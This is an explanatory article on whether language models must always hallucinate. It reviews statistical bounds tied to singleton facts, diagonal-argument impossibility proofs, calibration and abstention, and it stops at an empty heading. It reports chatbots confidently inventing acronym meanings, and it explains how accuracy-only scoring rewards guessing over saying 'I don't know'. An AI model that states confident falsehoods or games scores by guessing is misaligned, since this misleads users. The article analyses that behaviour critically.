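# Do AI labs and universities agree that language models will always hallucinate?

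## What hallucination is and what "permanent" could mean

Large language models are the computer programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They sometimes produce fluent, specific, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, groups at AI companies and universities have published proofs, experiments and measurements that people often cite together as evidence that hallucination is inherent in the technology and will never go away. The question is whether these groups agree on that, and whether their results support it.

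On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. They report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the initials, and described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. In genomics, PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a software pipeline. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to map the variation among many genomes. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

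The problem extends beyond obscure acronyms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. It adds that existing techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level many high-stakes settings require.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next word in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole passage, so the trained model approximates the distribution of text in its training data.

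After pretraining, a language model is a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it continues with a date, because dates usually follow such words. If Kalai's birthday never occurred in the training data, the date will almost certainly be wrong. Pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post for general readers, explains that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language.

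Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it first on sample conversations with good answers, and then on judgements of its own answers, adjusting the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. When people supply the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers can use post-training to make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong, but they can also unintentionally make it guess more.

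### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to all 365 dates for a stranger's birthday is well calibrated, but any date it outputs has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Conversely, Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always answered correctly while declaring 0% confidence would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration.

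Base models tend to be well calibrated, and post-training tends to make their calibration worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests calibration on the meaning of answers rather than on multiple-choice letters. Nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, but they became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline after post-training to what developers measure, since they train for accuracy and few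 of them track calibration.

Abstention is a response such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. What counts as abstention is partly a matter of convention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes refusals on grounds of harm as well as admissions of ignorance. It also allows for partial abstention, in which a model says it doesn't know and then guesses. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle questions that have no answer, is stricter and does not count a response that answers the question as written without sufficient caveats. ChatGPT's reply about PGGB shows why graders need such a rule. It noted that the letters can stand for different things, then asserted an invented meaning.

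Abstention also complicates scoring. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so abstentions count as failures, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions out of 100. One guesses at the other 40 and gets 4 right, for an accuracy of 64% and an error rate of 36%. The other abstains on those 40, for an accuracy of 60% and an error rate of zero. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy places the model that guesses above the one that abstains.

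### False against what?

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed along with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Both definitions compare the output with the input. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) gives a simple example in which the input states that Einstein was born in Ulm and the output says he was born in Berlin.

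Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, researchers started to judge answers against facts about the world, so "The capital of Canada is Toronto" counted as a hallucination too. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this in *HalluLens*, a test suite from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the model's training data, and treat conflict with facts about the world as a separate problem, which they call factuality.

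Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks a model in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers that they took place in Tokyo in July and August 2021. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination. It doesn't contradict the prompt either, because the prompt contains only the question. If the user had pasted an article about the Paris Games above the question, the same answer would contradict the prompt. A true answer can also be a hallucination when checked against the prompt. For example, if a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document,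 the answer "Paris" contradicts the prompt.

Researchers fairly consistently use "intrinsic" hallucination to mean a contradiction of the prompt, but they define "extrinsic" hallucination in different ways. Anh-Hoang and colleagues use it for information that is absent from the source but that nobody can immediately call incorrect; Bang and colleagues use it for inconsistency with the training data; and Kalai and colleagues, in 2025, use it for output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. Two groups that report rates of extrinsic hallucination may be counting different things. The training-data standard is also hard for outsiders to apply, because developers rarely publish their data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that for popular question sets such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA, researchers generally haven't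 established that the answers were in a model's training data.

Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. They argue that anyone who calls an output a hallucination should specify a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that was available to the model, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. Suppose a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that he has no real address. The scheme explains why a summarization researcher and a question-answering researcher can disagree about whether that reply is a hallucination. The scheme is less clear about guesses. Under its formula, an invented birthday is a hallucination like any other false claim. In their commentary, however, Liu and colleagues want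 to reserve the word for a wrong internal picture of the world. They set apart the cases that matter most to Kalai and colleagues, in which training has taught a model to sound confident when it is uncertain.

A false answer misleads chatbot users regardless of what the training data contained. From here on, "hallucination" therefore means a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently, where falsehood is judged against the world rather than the training data. This standard is stricter for recent events, because a model with fixed training data must look them up or decline to answer.

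### Existence, rate and permanence

"Language models will always hallucinate" can mean three things. The existence claim is that every model answers at least one question falsely. The rate claim is that models trained in a specified way give false answers at or above a specified rate. The permanence claim is that no method can bring hallucination close to zero while keeping models useful.

A postal service can illustrate the difference between three kinds of claim. An existence claim would be that sorters, however careful, will get some address wrong. It leaves open how many letters go astray. A rate claim would be that sorters who work from handwritten addresses without postcodes misdeliver at least two letters in a hundred. That could be true forever, but it would apply only to a service that works that way. The permanence claim would be that no postcode, scanner or return-to-sender rule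 could ever bring misdelivery near zero while the mail still arrived.

A language model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs and still hallucinate very rarely. Similarly, a calculator that gets every sum with more than thirty digits wrong is wrong on infinitely many sums, but a shopkeeper could use it for a lifetime without seeing an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, start from a version of a known theorem, that there is a standard of correct answers under which every computable language model fails on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, with enough training data of sufficient quality and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

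The two results are compatible because very long inputs are rare. Let *q*(*n*) be the probability that an input is *n* characters long. These probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that an input is longer than *N* characters shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, even though there are always infinitely many such inputs. In principle, a model could fail on all of them and still almost never fail in use. Suzuki and colleagues do not show that any real training set is large or clean enough to achieve this.

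Claims about how often models hallucinate depend on their conditions. For example, Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They deliberately limited this claim to base models. In the same paper, they describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

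That system asserts nothing false when it abstains, but it can still hallucinate under the theorem's definition, so it doesn't disprove the existence claim. Suzuki and colleagues define a hallucination as any output outside the set of acceptable outputs for a given input, so "I don't know" counts as one wherever the set leaves it out. In the ordinary sense of the word, the existence claim covers only models that keep answering questions beyond what they can get right.

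The existence and rate claims can therefore both be true while the permanence claim is false. For example, a base model might invent dates for a fifth of the birthdays people ask about. Post-training could make it abstain on nearly all of those, so that the resulting assistant answers most everyday questions correctly and one in a million falsely. The assistant would still get some questions wrong, and the base model would have hallucinated as often as the rate claim predicted, but the assistant's hallucination rate would be close to zero and it would be useful.

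Writers on the subject often treat one claim as if it were another. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) infers "a persistent challenge across a vast range of inputs" from a theorem about infinitely many inputs. This does not follow, since an infinite set can make up a vanishingly small share of what people ask. The headline of heise online's *OpenAI Paper* called hallucinations "apparently unavoidable", while OpenAI rejected that reading in its post on the same research. OpenAI holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody could determine the answers to some questions, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain.

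Whether abstention is enough depends on what counts as useful. The database with a calculator reaches zero hallucination, but few people would want it as an assistant. Liu and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a software agent that has missed the "Submit" button on a web page may correctly report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form is still not submitted. The acceptable rate of hallucination also varies. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a hallucinated capacity limit for an elevator. Someone who expects a model to attempt nearly every question will find the claim that hallucination is permanent far more plausible than someone who accepts frequent admissions of ignorance.

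Some of the evidence consists of mathematical theorems about pretrained models, all computable models, and trade-offs between truthfulness and other goals. The rest comes from controlled experiments on training and scoring, studies of what happens inside the models, error rates measured across companies and years, and the conclusions of researchers and company leaders.

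## The statistical lower bound for pretrained models

As the birthday example showed, a base model tends to invent facts that were missing from its training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often base models hallucinate. They presented it in 2024 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. They then worked with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI to extend the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". These theorems are the main support for the rate claim.

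### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. Ordinary text is full of such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to treat them as likely. But almost any such sentence it makes up will be false, because there are far more possible lunches than lunches people actually ate. This kind of prediction is useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a chatbot that completes the whole sentence this way is inventing a fact.

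How much a model invents depends on how much its training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on counting species. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Kalai and Vempala apply the same estimate to facts. They divide the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of training examples. The result, called the singleton rate, approximates the probability that the next fact in fresh text will be absent from the training data.

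Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Every document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and no user writes a strange prompt to induce an error. The crucial assumption is that, after training, all the statements the model hasn't seen are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts about what someone ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and correctly produce an inequality that nobody has written. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on such systematic facts.

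Miscalibration in this formula concerns whole pieces of information, not single words. A model is calibrated if the facts and falsehoods it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in natural text. Word-level calibration would be too weak to explain hallucination. Trigram models, older models that predicted each word from the two before it, were well calibrated word by word, but they rarely misled anyone because they mostly produced gibberish.

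The bound is weak for facts with few alternatives. A birthday has only 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the term with the factor of 300 comes to 300/364, or 0.82. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is then above zero only if the singleton rate exceeds 82%. For lunches, which have vastly more possible falsehoods, the term is close to zero.

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They say their result explains why developers need post-training, which reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated.

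### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues published the later work as a preprint in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It starts by comparing the task of generating a true statement with that of judging whether a given statement is true. They call the judging task the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test statements are true, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are false, drawn with equal probability from all plausible falsehoods. The judge labels each statement valid or invalid, and err_iiv is the share it labels wrongly.

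Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible falsehoods, and |V| and |E| the sizes of these sets. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is the probability each falsehood would have if someone picked one evenly at random. Writing err for the probability that the model generates a falsehood, Kalai and colleagues prove that

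err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

In the proof, if the judge mistakenly accepts a falsehood, the model must have given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The falsehood's weight in the test is only half of 1/|E|, because falsehoods make up half the test. The model therefore generates the falsehood more than twice as often as the test includes it.

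Suppose the judge rejects some truths, and that these make up 20% of the training text. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output must also consist of statements below the threshold. Hardly any of that output can be true, because at most |V| true statements fall below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of no more than |V|/|E|. The rest of the 20% is false. The rejected truths had a weight of only 10% in the test, so the false output is again about twice the judge's error.

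In an imaginary town of 1,000 people, the records mention every birthday equally often, but the training data happen to include only 800 of them. A calibrated model gives each of those 800 true statements its correct probability of 1 in 1,000. Because the data don't favor any date for the other 200 people, the model spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over 200 × 365 = 73,000 statements, giving each a probability of 1 in 365,000. There are 364,000 possible falsehoods, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000, and each of these guesses falls just below it.

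When the model acts as a judge, it accepts the 800 birthdays it learned and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are on the 200 true birthdays missing from its training data, which make up 10% of the test. Doubling that and subtracting |V|/|E|, which is 1/364, gives a lower bound of 19.7%. The model's actual rate of false statements is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is right by luck.

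### Why ordinary pretraining keeps δ small

The inequality holds for every model, but it guarantees nothing when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining makes δ small.

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each piece of training text. If 85% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 80% of the training text does, δ is 0.05. The model can be adjusted by multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by a factor *s* and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is 0.85 − 0.80, which is δ, so making *s* slightly smaller would reduce the loss. A model with a nonzero δ has therefore not reached a minimum, and further training would push δ towards zero.

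This requires a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment and a training run that gets close to a minimum. Both are plausible for large neural networks. The requirement is also weak, because δ concerns a single threshold. A model that knew nothing and gave every plausible statement the same probability would have δ = 0. Anyone with access to a model and its training text could estimate δ by counting how many training samples and how many of the model's outputs exceed the threshold. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence from real systems, such as GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions, but it concerns related kinds of calibration rather than δ itself.

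The pressure to hallucinate comes from fitting a model to the distribution of text. It would remain if developers replaced the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with a new architecture trained towards the same goal. The argument doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time either, because any probability distribution over documents can be written as a series of next-word probabilities.

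### The birthday theorem

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with something that a developer could count. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance picks one of them as correct, independently of every other question. The training data consist of questions with responses. Each response is either the correct answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. Let sr be the singleton rate, now the number of questions that receive an actual answer exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model for which

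err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and the abstention.

The key step in the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, is to change the order of events. Training can't depend on answers missing from the training data, so we can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. The model then can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than a coin toss on unseen questions, so its judgments there are wrong half the time on average. Unseen questions therefore add half the probability of meeting one to the model's overall error as a judge. Doubling that gives the full probability, which Turing's method estimates from the singletons.

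Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. They construct a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where max|E| is the largest number of possible wrong answers to any one question.

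Take birthdays, with 364 wrong answers each, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0. The two formulas then give these figures:

| Birthday examples in the training data (*N*) | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Most that the calibrated algorithm errs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The familiar statement that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination is thus an approximation for very large *N*. With 1 million examples, the term containing √*N* subtracts almost 12 percentage points, and below roughly 330,000 examples the theorem guarantees no minimum rate. This reflects slack in the proof as well as the behaviour of models. A calibrated model trained on fewer examples may well hallucinate at close to the singleton rate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. According to Kalai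 and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns have since largely confirmed the predicted relationship.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If the training data mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two obscure birthdays once each, the rate is 20%, because two of the ten examples are singletons, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up in the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users don't ask questions in those proportions, and suggest that error rates may be even higher as a result. That seems right for users with unusual questions, but users who mostly ask about famous people could see fewer errors than the formula predicts.

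Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data doesn't remove the problem either, because they don't teach the model which facts it doesn't know. Suppose the training text gives a date for nine out of ten birthday questions and "I don't know" for the tenth. A calibrated model will copy those proportions, even for people it has never read about. It will abstain on a tenth of the unseen birthdays and invent dates for the rest.

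More training data might lower the bound, but not reliably. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. Added text includes obituaries and minutes of town meetings, which contain new facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

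### Capitals, citations and letter counting

Most country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The lower bound is then negative, which means missing information doesn't force a model to hallucinate capitals. A model could still get them wrong for other reasons, but in practice this is rare.

By the same reasoning, models shouldn't have to invent books and articles. Authors want readers, and even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' web pages, in their CVs and in several indexes. But made-up references have been among the most notorious hallucinations, and a few have reached courtrooms. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. A database built from the same training text would do better. These errors come from a particular kind of model, so the singleton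 theorem gives no reason to think they are permanent.

Letter counting shows what "poor model" means here. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7. The models weren't missing any facts, because the word was in the question. But language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks that often contain several letters. This word might arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

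The reduction covers such cases as well. Consider every judge that one could obtain by changing a model's weights and threshold while keeping its design, and let opt be the error rate of the best of them. If even the best judge is poor, the model must generate errors at a rate of at least 2 · opt, less the same small terms as before. When each question has exactly one valid response and abstaining isn't allowed, δ drops out, and the bound becomes

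err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/*C*) · opt

where *C* is the number of choices. A trigram model illustrates this. Give it the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", equally often, with "her mind" and "his mind" as the choices. It sees only the last two words, "out of", so it can't distinguish the two cases, and the best possible judge is wrong half the time. With *C* = 2 and opt = 1/2, the error rate is at least 1/2. No amount of training text would help, but a model that reads the whole sentence solves the problem easily.

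Some questions require more computation than any model could feasibly do. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. If the cipher is secure, no feasible program can tell the correct decryption from a wrong one, so a calibrated model that answers such questions will almost always be wrong. Better data or a better network wouldn't change this. But "I don't know" would be a valid response, and this bound also includes δ.

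### How abstention escapes the bound

In a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the preprint gives the database with a calculator described earlier as a counterexample. That system is consistent with the theorems because its abstentions give it a large δ.

The imaginary town shows why. If the model has the same 800 birthdays as before but puts the remaining 20% of its probability on "I don't know" instead of on invented dates, it generates no falsehoods. As a judge it still rejects the 200 unseen birthdays, so 2 · err_iiv is still 20%. But all of the model's output now lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, which contains no abstentions, so δ is also 20%. Subtracting δ brings the bound slightly below zero, so an error rate of zero satisfies it.

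The same holds in the birthday theorem. The algorithm that Kalai and colleagues built for their upper bound records the questions it has seen answered, and one could alter it to abstain on all others. By their definitions, δ would then equal the probability of meeting an unseen question that the training text would have answered, which is approximately the singleton rate. The two terms cancel, and the altered algorithm makes no errors.

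The model that abstains also loses very little accuracy. In the town, it is right 80% of the time, while the model that guesses is right about 80.05% of the time because it occasionally guesses a date correctly. For facts of this kind, then, a model can avoid hallucination without becoming useless. The database with a calculator is useless for most purposes because it contains so little, not because it abstains when it should.

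Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated by their measure, which means only that it says "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. If asked how confident it was, such a model could still give estimates that closely match how often it is right.

A miscalibrated model can still hallucinate, though. One that always gave the same false birthday would also have a large δ. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026), of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, returned to Kalai and Vempala's original setting and dropped the requirement of calibration. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data, and they prove that such a model almost certainly hallucinates. If it spreads that probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates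 the probability on one, that one is probably false. If the unseen statements outnumber the facts by a million to one, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones.

In that setting, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never outputs a statement that was absent from the training data. This result depends on Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't prove that models must always choose between novelty and truth. The assumption fails, for example, when a model produces a new statement by correctly adding two large numbers. The result therefore limits what a model can safely say about facts such as strangers' birthdays and lunches, but not what it can work out. A model can also still abstain, provided that "I don't know" occurs in the training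 data.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new statements in the models' output closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured plausibility more than truth. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even while the model continues to produce new statements.

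A model can also avoid the bound by looking facts up. The birthday theorem assumes that all of the model's information about the answers comes from its *N* training examples. A model that searches the web and finds an obituary has information from outside those examples, so its answer is no longer a guess. If the search fails because the birthday is unlisted, the model must still abstain.

To abstain correctly, a model has to identify which facts it lacks. The altered algorithm does this perfectly because it keeps a complete list of the questions it has seen answered. A neural network has no such list, and the theorems don't establish how well it can learn to identify missing facts without one. In a talk on 1 December 2025 about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He and his co-authors attribute its persistence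 largely to tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

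## Proofs that every computable model errs on some question

The statistical bounds apply to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text, and a model can avoid them by abstaining. In January 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore, published *Hallucination is Inevitable*, whose argument doesn't depend on the statistics of text. They set out to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Their theorem is often cited for the claim that every model errs on some question.

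### The diagonal argument

Nobody has a formal definition of truth that covers everything people say, so Xu and colleagues replace the real world with a simpler "formal world" in which every possible question *s* has exactly one correct answer, *f*(*s*). They require the function *f* to be computable, which means that a program with unlimited time and memory could work out any answer. A language model in this setting is also a computable function, one that takes any string of text and returns another after finitely many steps.

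Developers train the model by showing it as many questions with correct answers as they like. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*. Xu and colleagues ask whether any training procedure could produce a model that matches *f* on every question, whatever *f* is.

The proofs use diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three questions, every answer is a number, and the correct answer to each question is one more than the bold number in its column.

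| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | **1** | 4 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **3** |
| Correct answer *f* | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Model A gets Question 1 wrong, Model B gets Question 2 wrong and Model C gets Question 3 wrong. Adding a fourth model wouldn't help, because one could add a fourth question and choose its answer in the same way.

The full proof does this for an infinite list. Xu and colleagues number all the models, with a separate entry for each stage of a model's training, and number all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number. No model on the list therefore matches *f* everywhere. But *f* is still computable, because a program can find the answer to Question 500 by running model 500 on it and changing the output. The proof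 works for any list that a program can generate. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in that class.

A small change to the proof makes every model on an infinite list err on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to Question *n* now has to differ from the answers of the first *n* models, instead of only the *n*th. In the table, the correct answers could become 5, 3 and 5. Model A must then err from Question 1 onwards, Model B from Question 2 and Model C from Question 3, although Model C also happens to get Question 2 wrong. Xu and colleagues apply this result to a list that contains a single model, and conclude that for any computable model there is some *f* on which it errs infinitely often. Asking the model to check its own work doesn't help, because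 a model that checks itself is also a computable function, so the result applies to it too.

### From the formal world to the real one

In the table, every model answers two of the three questions correctly. With a million models and a million questions, the same construction would allow each model to answer 999,999 correctly. The proof therefore shows that errors exist but not how often they occur. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers little insight into probabilities and doesn't explain why models hallucinate on problems they are computationally able to solve.

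The proof fixes the models first and then chooses the correct answers to contradict them, but the capital of France doesn't depend on what any model answers. Xu and colleagues respond that the formal world is part of the real one. In an email quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they wrote that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it shows that every model fails to learn some function, not that the facts people ask about form such a function.

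A user can, however, ask a diagonal question about the real world. Suppose the user asks a model "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and insists on yes or no. If the model answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, it is wrong because it did. Any model or person that must choose between the two gets the question wrong. The example therefore shows that models that must always answer will err on some question, but it gives no reason to distrust them on subjects such as geography. A model that can reply freely can avoid the error by pointing out that neither answer can be correct.

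Xu and colleagues looked for less contrived failures among tasks that require a lot of computation. They asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so no program can list them all in polynomial time. Each model had three tries at each length. Llama 2 succeeded with strings of up to two letters, Llama 3 up to three, GPT-3.5 up to five and two versions of GPT-4 up to six, but none could list all 128 strings of seven letters.

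That experiment doesn't confirm the theorem. A list of 128 short strings is far too small for exponential growth to be the obstacle, and its 896 characters were well within what the models could output. One version of GPT-4 also listed all the five-letter strings of a, b and c but failed with x, y and z, although the two tasks need the same computation. The models were making avoidable mistakes, and the prompt forbade them to respond with a script, which would have solved the problem in a few lines.

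Xu and colleagues state that their theorem also doesn't apply to models that can get information about *f* from a search engine or database, because it assumes that a model learns about *f* only from examples of questions and answers. They regard how useful such help is at scale as an open problem. In one version of their abstract, they conclude that language models "will therefore always hallucinate". In the other, they add the condition "if used as general problem solvers", which matches the theorem better.

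### What remains after abstention

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it differs from the one correct answer. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues relax this by allowing a model to refuse any number of questions, and they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, it will hallucinate "in some formal world".

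That last phrase weakens the conclusion considerably. A program that adds whole numbers correctly and abstains on everything else errs in a formal world where the correct answer to 2 + 3 is 6, but it never errs in the real world. So the diagonal argument doesn't prove that a model that can abstain must answer some real question falsely.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents unsolvable problems as a dilemma, since a model that refuses to answer is incomplete and one that answers hallucinates. These are different failures, because a user who gets no answer isn't misled. Imamura's *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) works out how much a system must leave unanswered if it never gives a wrong answer.

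Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every statement that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove and no to every statement that they disprove. If one could, its yes answers would form a computable set that contained every provable statement and no disprovable ones, and logicians have known for decades that no such set exists. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that the axioms settle, because if it abstained on only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand.

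The program could do better if it were allowed to run forever, searching for proofs of the statement and of its opposite at the same time. It would eventually answer every question that the axioms settle. On the rest it would search forever, and a user who was still waiting couldn't tell whether an answer would ever come.

This limit doesn't apply to all of mathematics. For arithmetic that uses addition but not multiplication, a program can answer every question correctly. Xu and colleagues still list that subject among the problems on which models are prone to hallucinate, because the time needed grows so quickly with the length of the statement. Imamura states that the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite set of facts, such as capitals or recorded birthdays, which a program can store in a table.

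*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes another theorem that leads to abstention, the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, which Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2024. It shows that an AI that never answers incorrectly, and that handles a question equally well however someone rewords it, must implicitly compute a function that determines when to say "I don't know". The theorem is about idealised machines, and it leaves open whether the confidence thresholds that developers use in practice come close to computing that function.

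### Arguments from undecidability and incompleteness

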